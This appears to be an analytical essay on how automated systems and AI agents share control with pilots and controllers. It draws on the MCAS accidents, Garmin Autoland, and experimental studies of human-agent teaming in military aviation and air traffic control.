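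Garmin Autoland was first used outside tests and demonstrations on 20 December 2025. Thurber (2025), in *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation*, reports that a Beechcraft King Air B200 carrying two pilots and no passengers suddenly lost cabin pressure as it climbed through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The pilots put on their oxygen masks, and Garmin's emergency descent mode, which takes the aircraft down to breathable air, engaged automatically. Neither pilot had collapsed, but according to Gate Checked's *Garmin System Autolands King Air Following Pressurization Issue* (2025), they let Autoland continue. It landed them safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver.

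Early reports said a pilot had lost consciousness, probably based on the aircraft's own automated radio message. AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation* describes tower-frequency recordings in which an automated voice reported pilot incapacitation and an emergency landing. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, then stated that both pilots had been conscious and capable throughout (Aviation A2Z, 2025). AVweb added an update describing the activation as a deliberate decision by the crew.

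So the crew could apparently have taken over, but official investigators have not confirmed this or explained why the crew didn't. The FAA announced an investigation, and the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, was collecting information to decide whether to open one. Neither agency seems to have published findings, so the account comes mainly from the operator, which has an interest in how people judge its pilots.

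There are plausible reasons for leaving the system on. The pilots could not immediately tell why the pressure had failed or whether something else would fail next. They were over the Rocky Mountains and wearing oxygen masks, which make it harder to talk. People short of oxygen also judge their own condition poorly, so a crew that feels fit can't be certain that it is. While Autoland flew, they could watch for errors and could still disconnect it. If they disconnected it and then began to lose consciousness, they might have had to rely on the system starting again.

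The radio message is the more troubling part of the case. Autoland cannot directly measure whether a pilot is conscious, so it infers incapacity from a lack of intervention, which also occurs when two healthy pilots decide to leave it on. The error seems to have done little harm in this case, because controllers would clear the airspace in either situation. But a controller who believes everyone in the cockpit is unconscious has less reason to ask the crew a question or offer them another runway. A different message for a crew that is fit and monitoring would remove the ambiguity.

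This use also falls outside the system's stated goal. Pilots who know that Autoland has worked in a real emergency may be more willing to leave it on in the next one, perhaps when they could do better themselves. One successful landing isn't enough to tell whether that would be overreliance.

### How MCAS worked

KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian report on the first 737 MAX accident, gives two reasons why Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. The first is that certification rules don't allow the control column to get lighter as the aircraft approaches a stall. The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tend to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A wing stalls if this angle becomes too large. The second reason is that Boeing wanted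 the MAX to handle so much like its predecessor that pilots would need no new simulator training.

MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, or tailplane. Pilots trim the aircraft by adjusting the stabiliser with switches on the control wheel, which relieves the force on the column. When the angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser by up to 2.5° to push the nose down. It stopped if the pilot used the trim switches, but if the measured angle of attack was still too high five seconds later, it started again and could make another full movement. The stabiliser could move only 4.2° nose-down in total, so two uncorrected movements would take it to its limit.

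On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column interrupted electric nose-down trim. Boeing had to disable this for MCAS because MCAS has to work near a stall, when pilots may well be pulling back. As a result, pulling back, a pilot's most natural reaction to a falling nose, no longer stopped the trim that was pushing it down.

If *d<sub>i</sub>* is how far MCAS moves the stabiliser in cycle *i* and *u<sub>i</sub>* is how far the pilot moves it back, its position after *n* cycles is

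$$T_n = T_0 - \sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i - u_i)$$

A pilot can continue indefinitely by fully reversing each MCAS movement, but reversing only part of it leaves the aircraft trimmed further nose-down each time, and each attempt also resets MCAS for another movement. KNKT lists leaving the trim switches alone as one of three ways to recover, because MCAS would then have stopped after a single movement. A brief correction could leave the aircraft worse off than no correction, which nobody could have predicted without knowing that trimming resets MCAS.

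### Lion Air flight 610

On 28 October 2018, engineers in Denpasar replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The replacement was misaligned by about 21°, most likely because of an earlier repair. On the next flight, to Jakarta, MCAS activated repeatedly. The captain knew about the sensor work, and an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told him the aircraft was diving. Even so, the crew used the cutout switches, which disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor, only after 3 minutes 40 seconds and 12 activations. After landing, the captain reported the airspeed and altitude warnings but not the trim problem or the use of the switches.

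The same aircraft left Jakarta the next morning as flight 610. As it lifted off, the captain's control column began to shake, which warns of a stall, and the two pilots' airspeed and altitude displays disagreed. MCAS was inactive because the flaps were still out. When the flaps came up, MCAS ran for ten seconds.

The captain asked for the actions that pilots memorise for unreliable airspeed, but the first officer did not know which ones he meant. The first officer took about two minutes to find the checklist and start reading. In one step, the crew must compare the airspeed indicators while the aircraft is trimmed and steady, which MCAS kept preventing. The controller, who did not know how serious the problem was, gave them eight heading changes.

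KNKT's timeline shows that after the crew raised the flaps again, MCAS activated 21 times in a little over five minutes, or about once every 16 seconds. The captain countered each activation with trim. He then asked the first officer to take the controls, and the timeline records no remark about trim during the handover.

| Time (UTC) | MCAS moves the nose down for | First officer trims up for | Trim reading |
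|---|---|---|---|
| 23:31:00 | 8 seconds | 1 second | From 5.4 to 3.4, then 3.5 |
| 23:31:15 | 3 seconds | 1 second, then 4 | 2.9, then 3.4 |
| 23:31:27 | 8 seconds | 2 seconds | 1.3 |
| 23:31:43 | 4 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.3 |
| 23:31:53 | Until the recording stops | – | – |

The captain had kept control by holding the reading around 5 or above. In this last minute, MCAS trimmed the nose down for 23 seconds before its final activation, and the first officer trimmed it up for ten. He was also pulling on the column, eventually with 103 pounds of force, above the regulatory limit of 75. He told the captain that the aircraft was flying down, and the captain, who was talking to the controller, answered that it was okay. All 189 people on board died.

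The first officer's training records mention difficulty handling the aircraft, and KNKT thinks this helps to explain his short corrections. But only the captain had a working method for coping with MCAS, and he probably did not realize he had one. As far as he could tell, he was dealing with a heavy control column, and he could not warn the first officer about a system that neither of them had heard of.

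### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

After the first accident, the FAA ordered airlines to add a description of the effects to the flight manual. It told pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 used the switches, but the aircraft still crashed.

NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how MCAS activated on a flight from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. Shortly after take-off, the left angle-of-attack reading rose to 74.5°, 59.2° higher than the right. Once the flaps were up, MCAS trimmed the nose down for nine seconds. About three seconds after it stopped, the captain partly reversed the movement. MCAS activated again five seconds after his correction. He fully reversed this second movement, but the aircraft was still out of trim from the first. The pilots discussed the cutout switches and apparently used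 them.

The switches stopped MCAS but also disabled the electric trim, which the pilots needed to reverse the trim changes MCAS had made. They still had a hand-turned trim wheel, but according to the preliminary Ethiopian report, the first officer tried it and said it was not working. The pilots had to keep pulling on the column. The recorder shows two brief electric trim inputs about 32 seconds before impact, so somebody had probably switched the trim motor back on. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. The crash killed all 157 people on board.

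The investigators disagree about parts of this accident. EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), the official Ethiopian report, attributes the crash to repeated MCAS commands and says electrical problems caused the false sensor data. The NTSB (2023) found that the sensor's vane broke off after hitting something, most likely a bird. It also called the Ethiopian finding about missing MCAS documentation misleading, because Boeing had informed all operators about MCAS four months before the crash.

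France's accident investigation agency, the BEA (2023), agreed with EAIB about MCAS's contribution but wanted more analysis of what the crew did between the vane's failure and the first MCAS activation. That request seems reasonable, but it doesn't weaken the case against the design, because the aircraft's safety depended on crews responding well to a complicated failure within a minute or two of take-off.

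The two accidents suggest that documentation should not be the main remedy. The Lion Air crew did not know that MCAS existed. The Ethiopian crew had received information about it and appear to have recognised the right procedure, but the procedure took away a tool they needed.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Certification requires a manufacturer to rate how serious each failure would be. Boeing rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", the second-lowest of four classes. It based this rating on assumptions about pilots that FAA guidance allowed.

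| Assumption | On the three flights |
|---|---|
| Pilots respond correctly within 3 seconds | Both Lion Air captains pulled on the column in that time, but the captain of flight 610 first used trim only after the ten-second movement |
| They trim away the extra force promptly | The first officer of flight 610 and, at first, the Ethiopian captain undid only part of it |
| They recognise a runaway stabiliser and follow the memorised procedure | One crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds, one never did, and one apparently reversed it |
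| Repeated activations are no worse than one | The effects accumulated when a pilot undid only part of each movement |

The Lion Air captains responded within about three seconds, but they were reacting to the force on the column, not to MCAS, and their response did not stop MCAS. Measuring reaction time alone would therefore have made the three-second assumption look sound.

The original design would also have been much less sensitive to delay. KNKT gives the stabilizer movement after three seconds as 0.81°, or 0.27° per second. At that rate, MCAS would have reached Boeing's original limit of 0.6° in about 2.2 seconds, before the pilot was expected to respond. After flight tests, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5° for low speeds, so a pilot who waited ten seconds had about three times as much movement to undo as one who waited three. The assumed reaction time now mattered far more, but the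 hazard rating stayed the same.

The official reports differ on how Boeing tested this change. KNKT writes that Boeing simulated an unintended activation only up to 0.6°, never to 2.5°. The NTSB writes that pilots re-evaluated the hazard in a simulator after the change and left the rating unchanged. Both agree that the tests moved the stabiliser without simulating the sensor failure that would cause this movement. The test pilots therefore faced one obvious fault, with no shaking column, disagreeing instruments or competing checklist. The accident crews faced several symptoms, and no display identified the fault causing them.

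An "AOA DISAGREE" message, designed to appear when the two angle-of-attack sensors differ, could have helped the pilots. The message was part of the certified design, but because of a software error it worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack indicator, which Lion Air had not bought. Boeing knew about the error and planned to correct it in a later update. The stabiliser's movement was also misleading, because pilots learn that a runaway stabiliser moves continuously, but MCAS paused whenever they trimmed.

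The "major" rating also made a single sensor acceptable. It allows a failure about once in 100,000 flight hours, whereas the next class, "hazardous", allows one in 10 million. KNKT estimated that 250 aircraft had flown 500,000 hours with two sensors each when one sensor failed:

$$\frac{1}{500{,}000 \times 2} = 10^{-6}$$

This rate meets the limit for "major" but is ten times too high for "hazardous", though an estimate from one failure is extremely rough. Boeing's longer record covers all 737s and shows 25 false stall warnings in 240 million flight hours, mostly from these sensors. That rate is close to the "hazardous" limit. On either figure, the sensor was reliable enough only if pilots could be counted on to deal with its failure. Because Boeing had chosen the "major" class, it did not have to do the more rigorous analyses that look for single failures with serious effects.

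In 2016, Boeing proposed leaving MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The reasoning was that MCAS worked in the background, pilots would not normally encounter it, and existing procedures covered its failure. But leaving it out contradicted the safety assessment, which depended on pilots countering MCAS when it went wrong.

### The redesign

When KNKT published its report, Boeing said it was changing how the sensors supply information and improving manuals and training, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2019). The FAA approved the final changes in November 2020.

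MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5° with the flaps up. It activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it can't move the stabilizer further than pilots can counter by pulling on the column alone. The message that the sensors disagree now works on every aircraft, and pilots must train on MCAS in a simulator.

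In both accidents, the sensors differed by far more than 5.5°, so the new MCAS would not have activated. If the comparison had failed, the limit on repeats would have allowed only one nose-down movement, which each crew could have held against. The crews would still have faced a shaking column and false airspeed readings, but those are survivable, as the many earlier false stall warnings on 737s show.

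Comparing two sensors can reveal a disagreement but not which sensor is wrong, so a failure of either now disables MCAS. If each fails once in a million hours, the aircraft loses MCAS twice as often as it would with one sensor that could report its own failures. The comparison is still worthwhile because MCAS matters only in rare situations near a stall. The same reasoning is behind "Do No Harm" in Auto GCAS, and it applies to any system the aircraft can do without for the rest of the flight.

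### Timing, authority, intent and sensors

Acting late helps Auto GCAS, but it can't be a general rule. Autoland acts many minutes before landing, and the crew in Colorado had time to watch it and disconnect it. So a system can act when the pilot no longer has time, or early enough for the pilot to correct it. MCAS did neither, because it began as soon as the measured angle crossed a threshold, when the pilots could still have handled a real stall themselves, and then left them only seconds between movements to work out what was happening.

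Auto GCAS and Autoland take over the entire aircraft, but Auto GCAS returns control after a few seconds, and the pilot can end Autoland's control with a single button press. MCAS appeared more restricted because it moved only one surface by a few degrees, but that limit applied to each movement and not to the total. Designers should therefore ask how far a system can take the aircraft if it keeps activating and the pilot's corrections are late and incomplete.

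This also makes repeated activation an interaction risk. MCAS activated according to its rule, and the first officer of flight 610 trimmed in the right direction every time, but their alternating inputs put the aircraft into a dive. An assessment that tests only one activation and one response can't find this risk. The fatal combination at Überlingen was different because it came from two conflicting instructions.

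The problem was harder to solve because MCAS did not show pilots what it was doing. Auto GCAS shows its markers before it acts, and Autoland announces its actions. Pilots could only infer the purpose of MCAS from its effects, which resembled a heavy control column or an ordinary trim fault. Its rule would have fitted on a card, which may not be possible for an agent that has learned its behaviour. But telling pilots what a system does is not enough by itself. The Ethiopian crew had information about MCAS, and Autoland's announcements were clear but partly false.

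Sensor redundancy would probably have prevented both MCAS accidents, and it is the easiest of these protections to specify. It fails when several sensors are wrong in the same way. On Lufthansa flight 1829 in November 2014, two of an Airbus A321's three angle-of-attack sensors froze at similar values, and the computers rejected the third, which was correct. The aircraft's stall protection pushed the nose down, and the crew recovered only after overriding it and switching off some of the air data units. More sensors would have corrected the radio message in Colorado only if one of them had measured whether the pilots were conscious.

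## Agents that pursue their own goals beside a crew

Better sensors give an agent more accurate data, but they don't change its goal. A goal-driven agent with accurate data and no faults can still make its crew perform worse. Its objective may leave out something the crew cares about, as the diversion score left out the traffic at Hanover. It may change its plan without telling the crew. Its contribution may also make it hard to see who caused an error, so that the crew corrects the wrong thing or never learns of its own mistake. A test of the agent alone could easily miss these interaction risks because the agent would still meet its objective.

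### Two routes and a missile battery

Here is an illustrative example with invented numbers. A military pilot asks a planning agent to choose between two routes.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Flying time | 24 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Fuel | 900 kg | 1,000 kg |
| Time within range of a missile battery | 4 minutes | 0 minutes |

The agent adds the minutes to the fuel in hundreds of kilograms and picks the lower total. The pilot also adds 5 points for every minute within range of the battery.

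$$\text{Agent:}\quad C_N = 24 + 9 = 33 \qquad C_S = 30 + 10 = 40$$

$$\text{Pilot:}\quad C_N = 33 + 5 \times 4 = 53 \qquad C_S = 40 + 0 = 40$$

The agent chooses the northern route and the pilot chooses the southern one. An engineer can't resolve the disagreement by changing the weights on time and fuel, because the northern route is better on both and scores higher with any positive weights. The objective needs a term for threat, and the agent would choose the southern route if that term deducted more than 1.75 points per minute of exposure.

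The omission can stay hidden for a long time. Suppose a storm adds 10 minutes and 200 kg to the northern route, which raises its cost to 45. The agent now proposes south, and the pilot agrees, assuming that it is avoiding the battery. Then the storm moves away before the routes diverge. The northern route costs 33 again, so the agent turns towards the battery. The pilot thinks the agent has abandoned an agreed plan, but the agent never planned to avoid the battery.

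If the agent announced "turning north, saves six minutes", the pilot would be warned of the turn and could tell from the stated reason that the agent may not have considered the threat. An agent that turns silently gives the pilot no warning and no reason to check, and MCAS also acted without announcing what it was doing or why.

If the pilot notices the turn late, takes over and goes back south, the detour uses extra fuel. The pilot may not notice the shortfall until much later, and will then probably blame the fuel forecast, which was correct for the planned route.

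Couch and Miller (2025) warn in *Ethical Human-AI Agent Interface Considerations* that agents often respond to a limited set of factors, and that the importance of those factors can change with context.

### Four autonomous pilots for one reconnaissance task

*Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency in Crewed Autonomous Intelligence Surveillance*, by Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues at Georgia Tech, studies people who ride in an aircraft that an agent flies. The participants patrolled a simulated area off San Diego and looked for enemy ships among fishing and cargo vessels. They had to fly close to a ship to classify it, but flying through the weapon zone around an enemy ship damaged the aircraft.

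Participants steered by clicking a point on the map, called a waypoint. The agent's four modes differed in how it responded to the click. *Joint Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance Mission Collaboration with Autonomous Pilots*, a presentation of the same study, also reports what participants said about each mode afterwards.

| Mode | What the agent does | Who avoids the weapon zones | Participants' view |
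|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoint | Flies a search pattern, but always goes to the participant's waypoint | The participant | Neutral |
| Collaborative | Accepts or refuses the waypoint and gives no reason | The participant | Negative |
| Collision avoidance | Goes to the waypoint but steers around the zones | Both | Clear favourite |
| Search optimisation | Suggests a better search pattern on request | The participant | Neutral |

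Thirty people completed the experiment, and the researchers analysed data from 27 of them. Twenty-two had no flight experience, four had less than ten hours, and one had a licence. Each flew all four modes twice, once with 10 slow ships and once with 20 faster ones, in an order that varied between participants. After each run they rated their workload on NASA's scales and answered one question about the scene, such as which quarter of the area held the most ships.

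The number and speed of the ships had a large effect. With more ships, the share of correct answers fell from 79% to 61%. On scales from 0 to 100, frustration rose by 13.1 points and mental demand by 9.9, and participants rated their own performance 16.4 points lower.

The mode significantly affected only two of the six workload scales, frustration (p = 0.0005) and self-rated performance (p = 0.0019). Participants were most frustrated in the collaborative mode, which fits what they said. But they also rated their own performance highest in that mode, and with few ships their situation awareness was best in it too. Agbeyibor and colleagues nevertheless write that the results support their hypothesis that an agent which shares authority without explaining itself would lower both. The frustration results support part of that hypothesis, but the results on self-rated performance and situation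 awareness don't.

One possible reason is that an agent that might refuse requests keeps people busy. Participants entered the most waypoints in the collaborative mode, although the difference between modes just missed significance (p = 0.051). Someone who has to check whether a request went through, and perhaps repeat it, probably looks at the map more, but this extra work would be an inefficient way to maintain awareness. With many ships, awareness was best in the search optimisation mode, in which participants had to review and approve the agent's suggestions.

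The experiment also can't separate the effect of the agent's refusals from the effect of its failure to explain them. In interviews, participants said the agent's lack of transparency was the main source of their frustration. They might have accepted a refusal that came with a reason, such as "that point is outside the search area", but the agent didn't give reasons in any of the modes.

Participants' complaint about search optimisation matches the two-route example. They wanted the suggested patterns to avoid the weapon zones, so the agent seems to have optimised the search without accounting for the threat. Because they could reject a suggestion, the omission took some of their attention. An agent that carried out its pattern without asking would have flown them into the zones.

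### A filter on the human's commands

The favourite mode relies on a mathematical filter called a control barrier function. For each ship *j*, the agent calculates

$$h_j = r_j^2 - D_j^2$$

where *r<sub>j</sub>* is the aircraft's distance from the ship and *D<sub>j</sub>* is the radius of the weapon zone. The value is positive outside the zone and zero at its edge. The agent then looks for the command closest to the one that would fly straight to the waypoint, on condition that

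$$\frac{dh_j}{dt} \ge -\alpha(h_j)$$

for every ship. The function *α* is zero when *h* is zero and increases with it, so the aircraft may approach quickly from far away but can't get any closer at the edge.

In a simplified case with invented values, the zone has a radius of 10 km and *α(h)* equals *h* per minute. At a distance of *r* kilometres from the ship, the highest permitted closing speed is then (*r*² − 100)/(2*r*) kilometres per minute. This is 7.5 at 20 km, about 1.8 at 12 km, and zero at 10 km. To reach a waypoint on the far side, the aircraft has to turn and fly around the zone.

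The participant chooses the destination, and the agent changes the path only where it would become dangerous. The agent displays its planned detour as a trail of green marks, so the change does not surprise the participant. Participants said this freed them to plan further ahead. They valued what they saw as full authority over navigation, although the agent would not fly them through a dangerous zone even if they wanted it to.

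The mathematical guarantee holds only if, at every moment, some command satisfies the constraint for all ships at once. This condition could be hard to meet if zones overlap or ships move towards each other. The agent also has to know where the zones are. In the simulator, the researchers gave it the positions and zone sizes of all the target ships. On a real patrol, the crew would be there partly to find out which ships are dangerous, so the agent would lack some of the information the guarantee depends on.

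A filter that works well can also hide a person's errors. A participant who clicks on the far side of an enemy ship without noticing the danger arrives safely, just like one who planned the detour. If the participant ignores the green trail, the outcome doesn't reveal the mistake, and the habit persists until the filter fails or lacks data on a ship. The study didn't test this. Switching the filter off without warning for a final run would show whether people who had flown with it had become worse at avoiding the zones.

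It is also unclear whether the favourite mode was the most effective. Agbeyibor and colleagues report how damage and mission time changed with the number of ships, but not how they differed between modes. They acknowledge in the presentation that the design limited comparisons between modes. The study is therefore better evidence of which mode non-pilots prefer than of how a professional crew should share authority with an agent.

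### The X-62A and its safety pilots

Agents trained by machine learning have flown a fighter jet with people on board. The jet was the X-62A, an F-16 that the US Air Force modified so that experimental software can fly it. DARPA, the US defence research agency, used it in its Air Combat Evolution programme, where the agents first controlled it in December 2022. In September 2023 they flew it in mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot.

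Safety pilots in the X-62A could disengage the agent and take the controls, but DARPA announced in April 2024 that they had not needed to during the dogfights. It also reported 21 test flights and changes to more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Officials didn't say who won, and emphasised that the aim was to learn how to test and trust such agents safely.

An unused switch is encouraging but is a limited measure of safety, because its use depends on what pilots consider dangerous, and an agent may fly badly for several seconds before a pilot decides to intervene. More informative measures would be how often the agent broke the safety rules for training fights and how quickly pilots noticed. Software changes between flights also make a pilot's experience of the agent last week a less reliable guide to what it will do today.

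The safety pilots also had an easier monitoring task than an operational pilot would. Their job was to supervise the agent, whereas the military wants such agents so that pilots can do other work.

Smith and Schnell (2026) studied this divided attention in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, with some funding from the same DARPA programme. Pilots rode through real combat manoeuvres while an agent appeared to be flying the aircraft, though the researchers only simulated its control. The pilots worked on other combat tasks, with and without a new system meant to help them divide their attention between those tasks and the agent. The researchers recorded the pilots' gaze, head position, workload, task performance and trust. With the system, performance and trust rose and workload fell.

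The improvement in performance is welcome, but the rise in trust is harder to interpret. Calibrated trust should rise and fall with how well the agent flies. A system that always raises trust could lead pilots to monitor the agent less closely than they should. To rule this out, researchers need to include flights on which the agent makes a mistake and count how many pilots catch it.

Researchers also have trouble inferring mental states from physiological data. Agbeyibor and colleagues cite a warning that classifiers trained on such data are limited by small samples, large differences between people and the lack of a clear ground truth. In their own study, heart rate variability showed no clear relationship with the number of ships, even though participants reported much higher workload when there were more ships.

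### When the agent offers to take control

Control can also pass back and forth between pilot and agent during a mission. *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated Rafale fighter. Participants had to strike ground targets, refuel in the air and avoid missiles and closed airspace. In one condition, an agent offered to take over heading and altitude, and the participant could accept or decline.

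| Condition | Mean performance | Missed strikes | Workload (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 64% | 33% | 14.4 |
| Autopilot that the participant switches on | 81% | 12.5% | 13.4 |
| Agent that offers to take over | 89% | 8% | 12.6 |

Practice may explain some of the large gains, because everyone flew the conditions in the order shown and then repeated them in that order. Only details such as map coordinates and radio frequencies changed between missions, so participants had always had more practice by the time they flew with the agent. The sample also seems to have been tiny. Most of the averages are multiples of one-eighth, which is what four participants flying each condition twice would produce. The researchers call the work a pilot study, and it is best read as a demonstration that the simulator works.

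Unlike the version they tested, the design behind the experiment may let the agent bypass the human's choice and take control by itself when time is short. This moves the agent from level 5 to at least level 7 on the ten-level scale just when the pilot is busiest. A pilot who has learned that the agent always asks first could then be surprised when it doesn't. Even an expected change of role can be hard. In *A Rulebook for Surprises*, Search (2026) describes test-flying collaborative combat aircraft, which are designed to operate with little direct control. He writes that his greatest challenge came when his job as a pilot changed "in a single keystroke".

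Couch and Miller describe a different way to handle the time pressure. They distinguish a human "in the loop", who takes part in every phase of a decision, from one "on the loop", who watches and can intervene. They argue that an agent can't make a single decision faster while a human is in the loop for it, but that one person can be in the loop for a high-level decision and on the loop for the lower-level ones that support it. Their example is identifying another aircraft as friend or enemy. The agent combines the sensor readings, and the display shows where sensors disagree so the pilot can decide which to trust.

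In the two-route example, the pilot would choose the route and the agent would fly it. That removes the worst disagreement, as long as the agent treats the route as fixed. It helps much less if the agent can replan along the way, because a decision that looks low-level can then undo the pilot's high-level one.

### Correcting the wrong adviser

To learn from a bad outcome, a crew has to know what caused it. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) tested this with a naval strategy game. The player commanded five aircraft to attack an enemy carrier and defend their own. Every minute, one learned agent recommended how many aircraft to send to attack, and another recommended how many to use for defence. The player had 30 seconds to decide, and a game lasted up to seven minutes.

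Thirty video game players took part, and the researchers analysed data from 26 of them. Each played six games after two practice rounds. Players could see the running score, but it reflected a series of linked decisions, so they couldn't easily tell which decision had lost them the game.

Neither adviser was ideal, but the defence adviser's timing hurt scores more. It tended to recommend launching several aircraft together as soon as attackers arrived. Players scored better when they launched aircraft late and one at a time, probably because each stayed active for only two minutes. The attack adviser recommended attacking early, but the timing of attacks affected the score less.

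Players should therefore have changed how they defended after a defeat. Instead, many who kept the same defensive strategy switched from attacking early to attacking late. They did this much less often after a good game (p = 0.002). After heavy defeats, players also tended to become more defensive overall (p = 0.043), although the best-scoring strategy was one of the bolder ones. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong agent for their defeats.

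That conclusion is plausible, but it relies on inferring blame from what players changed. The two advisers drew on the same five aircraft, so a player who delayed the attack kept more aircraft available for defence. Such a player may have correctly decided that the defence was failing but chosen a poor remedy. Parakh and Feigh offer much the same explanation. Some players did revise their defence. Players whose defence had matched the defence adviser's recommendation changed strategy after a bad game significantly more often than the most cautious players did (p = 0.011).

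The result shows fairly clearly that people changed a less important decision after delayed failures. It is weaker evidence that they blamed the wrong agent. An experimenter could distinguish the two by asking players after each defeat which adviser had caused it, and by giving each adviser its own aircraft.

The game doesn't show how large the effect would be among pilots, but the conditions that produced it also occur in aviation. The players were aged 18 to 39 and had known the game for about an hour, whereas pilots train for months on the systems they use. Airlines also have flight recorders and engineers who can investigate a failure. But the game had only two advisers with clearly separate roles, while a cockpit has more systems, and their effects overlap. Experienced people can also pass on an incomplete account of what went wrong, as the captain did after the flight before the first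 MCAS accident.

Evidence from pilots is limited. According to Nordot's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, fighter pilots' trust in one part of a system can affect their trust in the whole, which researchers call the pull-down effect. Experienced pilots could still tell reliable drones from unreliable ones, which suggests that expertise helps, at least when pilots can see each drone's behaviour separately. The result is less reassuring for agents whose effects combine before the pilot sees them.

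### A digital air traffic controller with its own flights

DLR has built an air traffic control agent, the Digital Interactive Reliable Controller (DIRC), that takes over whole flights. It gives instructions directly to aircraft while a human controller handles others in the same sector. It is meant to let one person run a sector that normally needs both an executive controller, who talks to the aircraft, and a planner. Europe is short of about 700 controllers, according to Böhm, Meier and colleagues in *Design and positioning of an HMI for cooperative working between human air*.

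DLR's *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* (2026) reports that in simulations, human and digital controllers together handled up to 25% more traffic than a sector's current maximum. DLR's *AI-Driven Automation and Flexibility for Air Traffic Control* gives the figure as 125% of declared capacity and adds that European controllers took part and handled the traffic safely and efficiently.

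The comparison is with an official limit, and neither account gives a result for two human controllers working the same traffic in the same simulator. Two humans might also have exceeded the limit, since a declared capacity normally includes a safety margin. The 25% is reported as "up to", so it is the best result, not the average. Böhm and colleagues cite simulations in which one controller with assistance tools but no DIRC handled up to 80% of capacity. The increase from 80% to 125% suggests that DIRC does a substantial share of the work, although the figures come from different studies.

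DLR describes the division of tasks as dynamic, with the human and the agent coordinating who does what. In the basic concept, DIRC handles the flights it can, and the human handles the rest and oversees DIRC's. One of the interfaces Böhm and colleagues designed could divide the work by area, time or individual aircraft.

The prototype test divided the airspace at a fixed altitude, with DIRC guiding all aircraft above flight level 365 (about 36,500 feet). DIRC contacted the human if it could not solve a problem or was sending an aircraft below that level. Participants liked the clear boundary but considered it complicated and unnecessary in an emergency, when the human has to act quickly. They also didn't expect DIRC to solve complex situations and preferred to guide the aircraft involved themselves.

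A boundary in altitude doesn't prevent the two controllers from affecting each other. Suppose DIRC resolves a conflict at 37,000 feet by sending one aircraft down to 35,000. This meets DIRC's own objective, but the human may have just cleared another flight to that level. If DIRC only announces the descent when it begins, the human has to solve a new conflict immediately. Gerdes, Jameel and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Synergies in the Skies* that a digital controller needs a model of the human's actions as well as of the traffic. DIRC could then predict the conflict and choose a different solution, or ask the human first.

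DLR doesn't seem to have published whether DIRC made mistakes in the simulations, or what happened if it did. The closest evidence comes from the prototype test, in which four controllers and six other experts looked at still pictures of traffic. A tone alerted them to a message from DIRC, they dealt with it on one of two interfaces, and then they had to find what had changed in the original picture.

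| Situation | Changes found, paper-strip style interface | Changes found, separate radar-style display |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict between aircraft | 100% | 88% |
| Emergency | 44% | 63% |
| Request for a direct route | 56% | 38% |
| All three | 67% | 63% |

Participants missed about a third of the changes, even though looking for them was part of the test. Finding one took nearly 14 seconds on average. The researchers attribute the differences between situations to the kind of change in each picture. There were too few participants to tell whether either interface is better. The pictures were also static, and the changes were not errors that DIRC had made. But the test resembles the real task in one respect, because a controller who has been busy with DIRC has to look back at the radar and notice what is different.

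A complete failure would be easier to notice but harder to manage. In a sector with a declared capacity of 40 flights an hour, 125% is 50 flights, and the 80% figure for a single controller with ordinary tools is 32. If DIRC stops, one person suddenly has all 50. The 18 flights above the single-controller figure are already in the air and still have to be handled. Böhm and colleagues write that a backup system must be able to step in automatically if the agent malfunctions. The sector can't safely accept the extra traffic unless that backup can carry most of DIRC's share.

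## From task analysis to certification: how a designer allocates the phases

A sector that relies on a digital controller needs a backup, human or machine, chosen in advance. The same planning applies to any part of a decision that a designer gives to a machine. For example, before building a diversion assistant for a two-pilot airliner, the designer can write down what the crew does now, propose several ways to divide the work, look for what could go wrong with each, and test the best ones by giving crews wrong advice.

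The selection criteria of 2000 list the effects on the pilot that a designer should look for, but they are little help in listing the tasks. SafeTeam's *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023), from a European research project, fills this gap with a three-step procedure for engineers who know little about human factors. It aims to "achieve 80% of the results for 20% of the cost", but still recommends bringing in specialists where possible.

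### Charting the crew's work

The designer starts with a hierarchical task analysis of the work as it is done today, breaking a goal into tasks and each task into subtasks until every item at the bottom is simple enough to understand. The designer then colours each of these items by who performs it and tags it with one of the four decision phases. An item that seems to need two tags should probably be split. For a diversion, the bottom of the chart might look like this.

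| Operation | Who does it today | Phase |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the weather at airports along the route | Crew | Acquisition |
| Work out landing distance and fuel on arrival | Crew, with software | Analysis |
| Consider what the displays leave out, such as traffic | Crew | Analysis |
| List the possible airports | Crew | Selection |
| Choose one | Captain | Selection |
| Reprogram the route and tell the controller | Crew | Implementation |
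| Compare fuel and weather with the plan | Crew | Acquisition |

The chart also records the order of the operations, including any loop. The designer can write "repeat until landing" beside the last row to represent the check in FOR-DEC, which the four phases alone don't cover. Listing and choosing airports have the same tag but stay on separate rows, so the designer can assign them to different parties.

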